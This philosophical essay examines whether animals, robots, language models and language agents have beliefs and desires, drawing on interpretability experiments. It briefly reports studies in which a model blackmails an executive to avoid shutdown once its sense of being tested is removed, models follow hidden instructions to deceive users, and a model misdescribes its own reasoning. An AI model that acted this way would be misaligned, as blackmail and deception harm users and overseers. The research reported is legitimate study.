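The trained network is one candidate for the thing that has beliefs. It consists of billions of numbers, which stay the same during a conversation. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that her cat is ill while Ben tells it that he has no pets. The same network produces both replies. It might believe that Paris is the capital of France, since it would say so to either of them. But nothing in the network records that Ana's cat is ill.

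That information is in the text of Ana's conversation, where it can affect every later reply. So the running conversation, meaning the network processing one particular text, is a better candidate for having beliefs about the cat. Another candidate is a language agent, a program that joins a model to memory, planning and tools. It might save a note about the cat and use it a week later to book a vet appointment.

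In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because, in a data centre, one machine may handle many conversations and one conversation may move between machines. Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which an operation leaves an office worker's brain with two separate sets of memories, one of work and one of home. Similarly, one network can support many conversations that have no access to each other.

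Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these entities. Roughly, something has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. This definition is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

Some critics deny that there is anything to talk to. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, calls the idea of talking to a model a category error, because the model just works its way through a text. That describes the mechanism fairly but, as with the robots, doesn't show that the system has no beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers leaves out experience. This omission matters to whether the system feels anything, but much less to whether it has beliefs.

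Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that the companion who seems to last through a whole conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate burst of processing, perhaps in a different place. This seems to be less of an obstacle to having beliefs than it sounds. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that her cat is ill, because her brain stores the information and she can use it when she wakes. The text of a conversation could likewise store information for the model to use in its next reply.

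Conversations are odd individuals, however. If Ana changes an earlier message and continues from there, she has two conversations with the same beginning, and there is no more reason to count one as the conversation she started than the other.

### Adding by two routes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

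When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model probably learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and to explain addition by predicting people's explanations. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method the model used.

The two paths are specialised and run in parallel, but the model has to combine their results to get the answer, so the example is not evidence of sealed modules. It is still reasonable to say that the model as a whole works out that the sum is 95, but not that it carried the 1.

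People also give false accounts of their own thinking. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache make this comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of replies to later research at Anthropic, and one of their examples is choice blindness. In a typical experiment, someone chooses one of two photographs of faces, the experimenter secretly hands her the other one, and she explains why she preferred it. Nobody concludes from this that she has no beliefs, but we shouldn't rely on what she or a language model says to find out how its parts are organised.

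### Looking for a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of consciousness. On this theory, the brain has many specialised modules that work in parallel and share little of their information. The workspace connects them by broadcasting a small selection of that information to all of them. Modules therefore help make a unified mind possible, since they supply the workspace with information and act on what it broadcasts. Someone who accepts this theory would judge whether an animal has a unified mind by whether anything connects its modules.

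Dehaene and Naccache, together with the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, later proposed how neurons could form such a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is the same thing as information about it entering the workspace. Someone could reject that claim and still think a workspace provides the integration that belief requires.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in several Claude models. As a model processes text, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers that later layers use. The researchers calculated how a small change to this list would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. They then averaged the result over a thousand samples of text. In symbols, they calculated

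J = average of ∂(final list) / ∂(list at this layer),

and used J to find a pattern of numbers for each word in the model's vocabulary. When the pattern for "spider" is present, the model is ready to say "spider" if the occasion arises, though it may never do so. Averaging matters because it separates this general readiness from an effect that occurs in only one context.

The researchers could also exchange one pattern for another. A list with five units of "spider" and none of "ant" would then have five units of "ant" and none of "spider", with the rest unchanged. When they gave a model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" pattern appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the phrase nor the answer. Exchanging it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, such exchanges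 produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A model can also use one pattern for several purposes. When researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three different questions about France. Across 16 kinds of question, swapping patterns worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. It failed mostly where the original pattern had been weak, especially with numbers. The successful trials show the kind of sharing that Carruthers looks for in bees.

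Other tasks do not depend on these patterns. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
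| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

After the exchange, the model answers questions as if the passage were French but goes on writing in Spanish. There is no simple answer to what it believes about the passage, as with the split-brain patient TJ and the object in her left hand. The researchers created this conflict, and without their interference the model's answers and its writing agree. But the experiment shows that information about the language reaches the model's behaviour by more than one route.

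Information can also move into the shared patterns when a task requires it. A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines starts each new line in about the right place, although the shared patterns include none for the number of characters. If someone asks how long the lines are, patterns for the number appear there, and changing them changes the answer. The wasp that builds a tower over her burrow seems unable to do anything similar with the tower's height.

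Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active patterns at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across enough layers, the model could answer almost no questions that required it to work out a middle step without writing it out. It could still classify text as positive or negative and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

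For a typical concept, these patterns account for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the model's internal state. Yet when the researchers changed only this part, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they changed the rest.

### How unified the workspace is

The method can detect only concepts that have a single token as their name, and it treats the workspace as a loose collection of words. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model puts them together. A belief that spiders have eight legs needs that structure, so a list of active words isn't enough to identify the model's beliefs. The successful exchanges suggest that the structure exists even though the method doesn't reveal it, since the model must somehow connect "ant" with a question about legs.

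Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of sealed modules. They also note that information in the brain can loop back through the same circuits, whereas in these models it passes through the layers once for each token. The model can extend its reasoning only by writing text and reading it back. They don't know what determines which information enters the shared patterns.

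Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They think the model meets their condition that selected information be globally available. They were less sure that it has "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then tested this by giving the model an artificial mixture of two country names. In the early layers, the model's internal state shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it tended to settle on one country or the other.

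The workspace also has a limited capacity, though the limit is hard to determine. About 25 word patterns are active at once, but many are related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, patterns for only about six of the words it had already read were active at any one time. When the words were all animals, patterns for dozens of animals appeared, including some that were not yet on the list. The model was probably representing the category rather than remembering each word.

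In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are not convinced that these form a unified stream. Some might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms and with little effect on one another. Their strong influence on the model's processing doesn't rule this out, because the method selects patterns for that influence.

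This doubt bears on the argument from modularity, which is about how much the parts of a system affect one another. The "spider" experiments show that one step of a thought can affect the next, and Butlin and colleagues count this as some evidence of a unified stream. Researchers could go further by giving the model two tasks from very different fields and checking whether a change to the shared patterns in one affects the other when it should. For example, if a model were writing a story about a shopkeeper while keeping her accounts, and researchers changed the pattern for what she sells, both the story and the accounts should change.

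Independent replication also matters, since Anthropic was studying its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on a model that anyone can download. His replication appears alongside the other replies.

### Steady facts and unsteady preferences

Lasting beliefs and desires require more than integration within one answer, because they should also lead to similar answers in different contexts. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tested whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices. A single ranking explained the choices of larger, more capable models better than those of smaller ones. This is evidence that these choices are not random. But a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked to choose and ignore the ranking at other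 times.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes where there is no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When it had a clear preference, they asked again but wrote the start of its answer for it, choosing the other option. In 88 percent of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had previously rejected. In 11 percent it stopped, and in the one remaining case it said it had no preferences.

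The model treated facts very differently. When the researchers made it begin with a factual error, or with an obvious mistake about what someone else would prefer, it argued for the error only 3 percent of the time and otherwise corrected itself or stopped.

This doesn't prove that the model has no preferences of its own. People can argue for a view they reject, as they do in school debates. The pattern for "BUT" was also much stronger when the model had to begin with the option it disliked than in the other tests, so its earlier preference seems to have left some trace. But we would expect a desire to have more effect than this on what the model says next, so on this evidence the model's preferences are less steady than its information.

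Some of its dispositions are harder to change. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which seemed to encode that the situation was a test. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 percent. In most of the others, it still refused because it considered blackmail wrong.

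Removing so many patterns may have disturbed other processing. Still, the result suggests that the model's behaviour depended partly on whether it took the threat to be real, as we would expect if it combined information about its situation with something like a goal. Its refusals in the other 167 runs suggest that some of its values don't depend on thinking that someone is testing it.

### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

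In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model by itself has desires stable enough to make it an agent, but they think language agents do. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident is a program that uses a language model and keeps a file of sentences in ordinary English.

The file starts with a short account of the resident's job, relationships and goals. The program adds a sentence for each thing the resident observes. The file soon becomes long, so the language model scores memories for importance and picks out those relevant to the present situation. It also draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for each day, which it can change as things happen. All of this goes back into the file.

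One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, she met everyone in town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers in her plans. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a resident believes whatever the file states and desires whatever the file says she desires. They then compare this proposal with the main philosophical theories of belief and desire.

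- On *dispositional* theories, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The resident meets this condition, since she invites people in ways that would make the party a success if her information is correct.
- On *interpretationist* theories such as Dennett's, it is enough that we can best make sense of her behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to her.
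- On *representational* theories such as Fodor's, she must have inner states that can be true or false and that cause her behaviour in roughly the way common sense would predict. Her stored sentences seem to do this.

Other theories are less favourable. If desiring something requires a disposition to feel pleasure at it, an agent without feelings has no desires. And if belief is whatever plays a certain role in *human* psychology, a system designed so differently may have no beliefs.

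The case for separate, structured states is stronger for the resident than for any insect. Carruthers has to infer that a bee has distinct beliefs and desires, but anyone can open the resident's file and read them. A programmer could also change one sentence in the file, such as the one giving the date of the party, and see whether the invitations, the shopping and the conversations all change.

A sentence in a file counts as a belief only if the rest of the agent uses it, since even a cookbook contains many true sentences and has no beliefs. Whether the agent uses the sentence depends on the search that picks out relevant memories. Suppose the file records that a guest is allergic to nuts, but the search misses this sentence while the agent plans a cake. The allergy then has no effect on the plan. People forget allergies too, so one failure would not show that the agent lacked the belief.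 But if the sentence affected conversations about health and never affected cooking, the agent would be much more like the wasp with her tower.

The network also affects what an agent does with a stored goal. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 professional roles, each with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant who should exaggerate risks to bring in higher fees. They scored each reply from 0 (the model refused and told the user about the instruction) to 1 (it carried the instruction out), and the average was 0.38. They then trained the model to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. The average fell to 0.05, even though nobody asked for reflections during the test.

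The instructions were the same before and after this training. These were short role-plays by a model with no lasting memory, but a language agent's goals also reach its network as text. If the sentence "You desire to deceive your clients" makes one network lie and another warn the client, the sentence alone can't be the desire. Any desire belongs to the file and the network together, which supports attributing it to the whole language agent.

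### Borrowed goals and borrowed characters

In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers gave the lack of unified agency as one reason to doubt that language models are conscious. They can take on many characters, and they don't seem to have stable goals and beliefs of their own. The preference experiment partly supports him. A language agent's file can make a goal more stable by bringing it back into the text day after day. A programmer could erase the goal in a moment, but surgery or a drug could also change what a person wants. An agent's goal is stable if it lasts through the agent's ordinary activities, and experimenters can test that.

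The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks we should describe chatbots as playing roles, and that a chatbot may play a range of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. He, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrate this with a guessing game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and answer questions about it. The chatbot need not have chosen anything, because each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object, so it did not have a particular one in mind.

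Gurnee and colleagues found that just before a model named a sport it had "thought of", the pattern for that sport was already present, but the model may have chosen the sport only then. A language agent could avoid this problem by writing its choice in its file at the start of the game and checking each answer against what it wrote, so that there would be a fact about which object it had chosen.

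Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a related objection. A novelist might write down everything her characters believe and want, then work out what each would do. If stored sentences are enough for belief, her characters seem to have beliefs too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the characters are like puppets. Any explanation of what a puppet does includes the puppeteer's own thoughts about what it should do, and they suggest that nothing controlled in this way has a mind of its own.

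This reply could count against language agents. If the network at the centre of a Smallville resident has thoughts about what that resident would do, then the resident is only a character whom the network imagines, as a novelist would. Stronger evidence that networks have thoughts makes this problem more serious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid it if the network has no thoughts of its own about the resident, but they would then have to say that the whole agent can think even though its network alone does not. That is possible on a homuncular view, where a mind consists of parts that don't have minds.

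Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, such as a cynic, a demon and a poet. The patterns that represent "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared when the model was about to speak as one of these characters, but not when it spoke as Claude. They did not appear in the base model, which had not yet been trained to write as Claude. This suggests that the trained model treats Claude as its default and the others as roles. However, developers may also have trained it to add disclaimers to fiction, which could produce the same patterns without any sense of who it really is.

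Playing a role does not remove the need for information and goals. An actor who plays a waiter on stage can carry empty plates, but if he plays one in a working restaurant, he has to remember which table ordered the soup and take it there. Similarly, a language agent that plays a travel assistant and books real flights has to use the right date, or the traveller will miss her meeting. The belief about the soup belongs to the actor, who also has a life outside the role. A language agent may have nothing that corresponds to the actor except its network, and the network does not store the date, so the belief about the flight, if there is one, would have to belong to the whole agent.

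## Criteria for attributing mental states to a whole system

If a language agent books a flight for the wrong day, we could say that it had a false belief about the date, or only that one program passed a wrong number to another. To choose between these descriptions, we need a criterion for when a mental state belongs to a whole system. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several, which differ mainly in how strict they are. A criterion should be strict enough that a thermostat doesn't count as having beliefs, but not so strict that ordinary people often fail to meet it.

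### Acting as one animal

One of the lowest standards applies to action rather than belief. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, argues that an organism can act without representing anything. On his account, an action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behaviour, not just from one of its parts. A single-celled paramecium swims by coordinating the beating of tiny hairs on its surface, so its swimming counts as an action, while its digestion is only something that happens inside it. Actions can also go well or badly by natural norms, which are standards that depend on what the behaviour is for. A paramecium that swims away from food is doing badly by these norms, even though it cannot know this.

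In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge argues that perception requires more than registering information. He thinks a desert ant's home vector amounts only to registration.

On this view, a digger wasp that drags a cricket into her burrow is acting, whichever subsystem controls her movements. Aguilera Dreyse's claim that the wasp merely switches between subsystems may still count against the wasp having beliefs, but it doesn't show that the act isn't the wasp's own. The criterion is hard to apply, however. A sneeze also involves much of the body, yet we don't usually count it as something a person does. If we sort such cases by what seems right, no experiment could show that we were wrong.

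Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Samir Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, describes a condition for attributing goals to an organism, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. An organism meets it if its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Biologists can then sensibly say that a cactus grows spines to keep herbivores away. But in some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from producing pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, so these genes can spread even though the plant loses one of its ways of reproducing. Okasha thinks this sterility is a goal of the genes and not of the plant.

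The wasp easily meets the condition of unity of purpose, because her navigation and her routine at the burrow both help her raise young, and would do so even if no information passed between them. But the cactus meets it too, so unity of purpose can't be what makes something a believer. Okasha doesn't claim that it is, since he thinks biologists usually mean such talk metaphorically.

An evolved purpose can also differ from the goal that controls a behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. They respond mainly to light, and we could say that they aim to keep it constant, but the behaviour probably evolved for another benefit, such as avoiding predators. Two subsystems could therefore serve the same evolutionary purpose without sharing a goal. An experimenter could test whether they share a goal, in the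 sense that matters for desire, by changing a need such as hunger and seeing whether both respond.

Wilson objects that few organisms would qualify as agents if every trait had to serve a single goal. People remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict, so he thinks unity comes in degrees. That seems right, and it means that some conflict between an animal's parts does not show that it isn't an agent.

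### Reasons within one domain

In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) and a later version of the same argument, Susan Hurley sets two conditions for an animal to have reasons of its own within a limited domain. It must combine means and ends flexibly, so that it can pursue one end by different means and use one means for different ends. It must also be able to make mistakes. These conditions require more than coordinated action, but they don't require concepts that the animal can use in every domain.

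A monkey might see that A dominates B and that B dominates C, and work out that A dominates C without ever seeing them together. It could use this in several ways, perhaps to choose an ally or avoid a fight. The same monkey might be unable to work out that tree A has more fruit than tree C after comparing each with tree B. Hurley presents this only as a possibility, but if such a monkey existed, it would be odd to deny that it had a reason to side with A just because it couldn't reason about fruit.

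A thermostat has a very simple form of this flexibility, since it switches the heating on or off as needed to reach whatever temperature someone sets. But Hurley thinks it can't make a mistake. If the room settles at the wrong temperature, nothing in the thermostat's behaviour determines whether it is pursuing one target badly or another one well. In her view, mistakes become possible when control is more complex (for instance, when a system predicts the results of its actions or trades one goal off against another) and something outside the system determines what it is supposed to do, as natural selection does for animals. She admits she has no decisive argument that these conditions are enough.

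Aguilera Dreyse objects that if a mind required an evolutionary history, no human-built robot could have a mind. This is a good objection to requiring natural selection, but Hurley also mentions culture as a source of purposes, and an engineer's intentions might be another. Aguilera Dreyse also thinks Hurley explains things in the wrong order. She counts reasons as the animal's own if they explain its actions as at least primitively rational, but he thinks we must first know what makes a system a single agent.

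Hurley doesn't require the brain's organisation to match the structure of an animal's reasons. On her account, an animal could have reasons even if its neurons formed a reliable but incomprehensible tangle. If she is right, we can't infer from a modular architecture alone that an animal has no reasons. Two replies to Hurley, however, question whether everyday psychology is suited to explaining animal behaviour. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), connects her account with an unresolved debate about how far, if at all, talk of beliefs and desires describes the mind's causal organisation. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that many kinds of control lie between simple habits and full intentional agency, but doubts that everyday psychology has the right concepts for describing them. On Sterelny's view, biologists could explain what a wasp does without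 deciding whether it has reasons.

### Making a food unpleasant

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed a test of whether an animal acts to get something it wants. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar. The experimenters then make it ill after it eats some, so that it comes to dislike sugar. Finally, they give it the lever again but deliver no sugar, because otherwise the rat could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant. If it presses less from the start, it seems to be combining what it knows about the lever with its new dislike. A rat that pressed purely out of habit would press as much as before.

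In one experiment on what psychologists call outcome devaluation, rats learned a different action for each of two foods, and the experimenters then made them averse to one of the foods. The rats stopped performing the action that had earned that food, without further training in the action, but only if they had encountered the food again after becoming averse to it. Similarly, hunger makes rats press a lever more for a food only if they have eaten that food while hungry before. Rats apparently have to learn from experience how much they want something.

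Dickinson also requires an animal's action to depend on what the animal has learned about the action's effects. Rats press a lever less when pressing makes less difference to whether food arrives. Rats and people also share an illusion about causes. Both normally act less when rewards arrive just as often without the action, but if a sound accompanies the rewards that don't follow the action, both carry on as if the action were working.

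Hurley contrasts pressing the lever with simply approaching the place where food arrives:

| Behaviour | When the food becomes unpleasant | When the behaviour no longer helps to get food |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the place | Declines at once | Continues |
| Pressing the lever | Declines only after the rat meets the food again | Declines |

So the same rat can be flexible in one respect and rigid in another, even when both behaviours concern the same food.

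Carruthers accepts that rats pass Dickinson's tests, but thinks animals that fail them may still have beliefs and desires. In his view, Dickinson wrongly assumes that any other behaviour must be innate or a habit. When a bird flies to seeds it hid months ago, its behaviour is neither. It combines a desire for food with a memory of where the food is, and it doesn't need the kind of causal belief Dickinson tests for, such as the belief that flying in a certain direction will *cause* it to arrive. Carruthers also thinks rats have to learn the value of foods because they eat so many kinds. An animal with a narrower diet could have desires whose strength doesn't depend on learning.

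The objection seems right that requiring an understanding of causes is too strict, and Okasha agrees. But it does not count against the devaluation test, which experimenters could adapt to navigation. They could train bees to collect differently flavoured syrups at two feeders, make one flavour unpleasant inside the hive, and see whether the bees stopped visiting only the feeder with that flavour. If they did, this would be evidence that bees remember what each place offers and combine it with what they currently want. A failure would be harder to interpret, since people also act out of habit, as when someone sometimes reaches for the light switch during a power cut without believing that it will work.

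Okasha suggests a looser standard, on which behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. Whether behaviour qualifies then depends on how good the other explanations are. He cites *Portia*'s detours, which seemed to require planning until experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. But such a rule doesn't obviously explain why spiders on a wrong route tended to give up, so it seems too early to call the case settled.

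### Access, generality and integration

Aguilera Dreyse sets the strictest criteria. He starts with explanations of what people do and asks how an animal or machine would have to be organised for the same kind of explanation to apply. He concludes that it would need access, generality and integration.

Aguilera Dreyse illustrates access with the example of John, who is visiting an unfamiliar city when he sees an old enemy in the street and turns back towards his hotel. John gets lost, stops to think and concludes that he is a few streets north of the hotel. Aguilera Dreyse credits John with a perspective, a single representation of his surroundings from which he can pick out a face or a place and use it in further thought. The early stages of vision, which extract edges and surfaces, do not give John anything he can use in this way. Blindsight is a failure of access because what the patient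 detects does not enter into her decisions.

John has no access to the calculation that told him where he was, either. Aguilera Dreyse accepts that this calculation is automatic and specialised, and that John still believes the result. A belief can therefore come from a module as long as the rest of the system can use what the module produces. This concession weakens his case against insects, because we can conclude little from a bee's specialised navigation system until we know what else she can do with its results.

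He uses "generality" to mean the full generality constraint, not the weaker version that Carruthers considers sufficient. This requires more than sorting things into categories. Pigeons can learn to sort pictures by whether they show a tree or a person, but they may only be grouping similar visual features. We would have to see whether they could use the category in other tasks and draw conclusions from it.

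Even people don't always pass this kind of test. Some psychologists claim that people notice when someone breaks a rule far more reliably if breaking it means cheating on a social agreement than if a rule of the same logical form concerns something else. Hurley answers that people have the general ability but don't always use it, and that we know this partly from their use of language. The test is therefore difficult to apply fairly to animals. A pigeon that fails to transfer what it has learned may lack the concept, or may have it and not have used it.

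Integration requires subsystems that serve the whole agent's goals and a general system that can override those subsystems. Here Aguilera Dreyse appeals to norms of rationality, but he doesn't require perfect consistency, because people would fail to meet that standard. He thinks we should judge an agent's rationality relative to its abilities and limits.

A believer can be only so irrational. An adding machine may still be an adding machine after a few small changes to its program, but after enough of them it gets no sum right and is no longer one. Similarly, if someone believes it is raining and leaves without her umbrella, we suppose she forgot it. If nothing she ever did made sense for someone who believed it was raining, we would no longer know what belief we were attributing to her. But on this view, consistency isn't enough for having a mind, since a perfectly logical machine could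 still lack one.

Aguilera Dreyse adds that a module's goals may serve an animal's genes rather than the animal. In some species, a male spider courts a female who is likely to eat him, which may spread his genes but does him no good. This argument is hard to reconcile with his criticism of Hurley. If evolutionary history is irrelevant to whether a system has a mind, the reason a goal evolved can't show that the goal isn't the animal's own. On a functionalist view, the spider's state could count as wanting to mate because of how it affects his behaviour now, even if the result is bad for him.

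His standard excludes thermostats and Genghis, but it probably also excludes rats, birds and, if integration is read strictly, the split-brain patient TJ. Access is the most useful of his three requirements because experimenters can test it one piece of information at a time.

### Eight cases compared

The table compares the main cases on five measures that draw on these criteria:

- **Integration:** one part can use another part's information in its own task, and the other part does more than block or adjust its output.
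- **Shared goals:** one goal guides several subsystems.
- **Recombination:** the system can use the same information for different goals, including in new combinations.
- **Error correction:** when something goes wrong, the system changes what it does in a way that reduces the error.
- **Predictive gain:** beliefs and desires predict the behaviour better, or more briefly, than the simplest alternative description.

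"Shown" means there is good evidence for at least one clear instance. "Shown absent" means we know the mechanism well enough to rule it out. "Disputed" means the evidence is mixed or has a plausible simpler explanation. "Untested" means there is no direct evidence.

| Case | Integration | Shared goals | Recombination | Error correction | Predictive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digger wasp | Shown | Disputed | Untested | Disputed | Disputed |
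| Desert ant | Shown | Disputed | Untested | Shown | Disputed |
| Bee | Shown | Disputed | Disputed | Shown | Disputed |
| Fruit fly | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Layered robot (Genghis) | Shown absent | Shown absent | Shown absent | Shown | Shown absent |
| Octopus | Shown | Shown | Untested | Shown | Untested |
| Person | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Language agent | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Disputed |

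Every animal shows some integration, but the amounts differ greatly. In the ant, two compasses contribute to one home vector. In the octopus, what the animal learns with one arm guides the others. The evidence for integration in wasps comes from *Ammophila*, which adjusts her hunting to what she finds in her nests. The tower-building wasp's behavior might not have been enough to show it.

Genghis corrects errors by lifting a leg higher after it hits an obstacle, and a thermostat does something similar. Error correction in this broad sense is therefore far too weak to show that a system has beliefs. Knoll and Rey's test is stricter, and they think the desert ant fails it.

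The language agent does better than any insect in the table. Some will take this as evidence that it has beliefs, and others as evidence that the measures leave something out. The agent is also much easier to study than an animal, and several of the gaps for animals exist only because the experiments are hard to do. Its entries for recombination and error correction come from experiments on the language model, not on a complete agent. Its predictive gain is disputed because a model often produces arguments for an option it has just rejected, so attributing a preference to it may not help predict what it will do next.

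### One line, many degrees or separate domains

Burge thinks perception is a natural kind, a real category that scientists discover, so on his view there is a fact about whether an animal perceives or only registers information. Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, also divide organisms into kinds, according to whether their control systems have intentionality, meaning states that are about something. But they equate intentionality with experience, which none of the five measures detects.

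There may be a sharp line, such as a requirement that a system contain separate goal states before it can have desires. Genghis has none. Above that minimum, integration and recombination vary gradually, and any exact point at which belief begins would be arbitrary. Okasha points out that a distinction can have borderline cases and still have clear cases on either side. The lack of a sharp line would therefore not imply that thermostats have beliefs or that people lack them.

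The evidence doesn't fit a single scale from no mind to a full mind. Neither of a rat's two ways of getting food is more flexible in every respect, and an octopus can choose by texture but apparently not by weight. To say which of two animals has more of a mind overall, we would have to decide how much each ability counts, and these experiments give us no basis for doing so.

It therefore makes more sense to attribute beliefs and desires within a domain, as Hurley does, and to specify what the system can use the information for. A bee may have a belief about where nectar is that she can use to forage and to dance, but not to judge a nest site. However, if we make the domains too small, every reflex could have its own, and even a thermostat would have beliefs about room temperature.

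We can avoid this by requiring some recombination within the domain. Suppose a bee collecting nectar comes across a source of water she doesn't need. If she later flew straight back to it when her colony was short of water, she would be pursuing one goal with information she had picked up while pursuing another. A fixed routine for nectar would not produce that flight, and neither would a habit, since the water had never rewarded her. A thermostat can't do this, because it has only one kind of information and one use for it.

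## What follows for moral status

Even if a bee wants water and knows where to find it, we may not owe her anything. A being has moral status if we owe it consideration for its own sake, and philosophers disagree about what gives it that status.

On one view, having desires that can go unsatisfied is enough for moral status. The argument from modularity would then matter a great deal, because if a wasp has no desires, we cannot frustrate them. On another view, a being must be sentient, or able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Showing that the wasp has no beliefs or desires would not settle whether she has moral status, since she might still feel pain. Her modular organisation would be relevant only as evidence about whether she feels anything.

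### Frustrated desire

Carruthers accepts part of the first view. He thinks that only creatures with desires that can be frustrated are possible objects of sympathy, but he doesn't think that every such creature has a claim on us. People who take certain forms of morphine report that their pain feels just as it did but that they no longer care about it, and we don't think they still need our sympathy. Carruthers explains their reports by distinguishing two nerve pathways. A fast one is responsible for the fine detail of a pain, and a slower, older one, which the morphine suppresses, is responsible for its awfulness. He concludes that pain matters morally because the sufferer wants it to stop, so we should ask whether an animal has desires that can be frustrated rather than whether it feels pain.

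The morphine case doesn't quite establish this. The drug may remove an unpleasant feeling as well as the desire for the pain to stop, and either change would explain why the patient no longer needs sympathy. Mikhalevich and Powell (2020), in *Minds without spines*, mention a similar dispute about people with pain asymbolia, who recognise pain but don't find it unpleasant. It is unclear whether the pain feels neutral to them or they are indifferent to it.

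Carruthers thinks that bees and jumping spiders have desires, and that their frustrations are of the same kind as those we sympathise with in people. He therefore considers them possible objects of sympathy, but he denies that we are required to sympathise with them. He imagines a man who was forced to watch a killer murder his family and who later finds the killer sinking in quicksand. The killer is suffering, but nobody could blame the man for feeling no sympathy.

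The obvious difference is that the killer, unlike the bee, is guilty. Carruthers accepts this, but replies that, for all anyone has shown, being an invertebrate might also cancel a claim to sympathy. That is possible, but he would have to explain why. We can see how a murderer could lose the sympathy of the victims' family, but it is much harder to see how being an invertebrate could have the same effect.

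He relies mainly on the intuition that insects make no direct claim on us, which he calls a "fixed point". Most people think they may walk down the street without looking out for ants, even though it would be easy to take more care. They would tell off a boy who pulled the legs off ants for fun, but Carruthers thinks this is because the boy believes he is making the ants suffer and is developing a bad character. He then sets out four beliefs that he thinks nobody can reconcile:

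1. When people suffer, the basic ground for our sympathy is their frustrated desire.
2. Invertebrates also have desires that can be frustrated.
3. The suffering of invertebrates makes no direct claim on us.
4. The suffering of some "higher" animals, such as dogs and horses, does make a direct claim on us.

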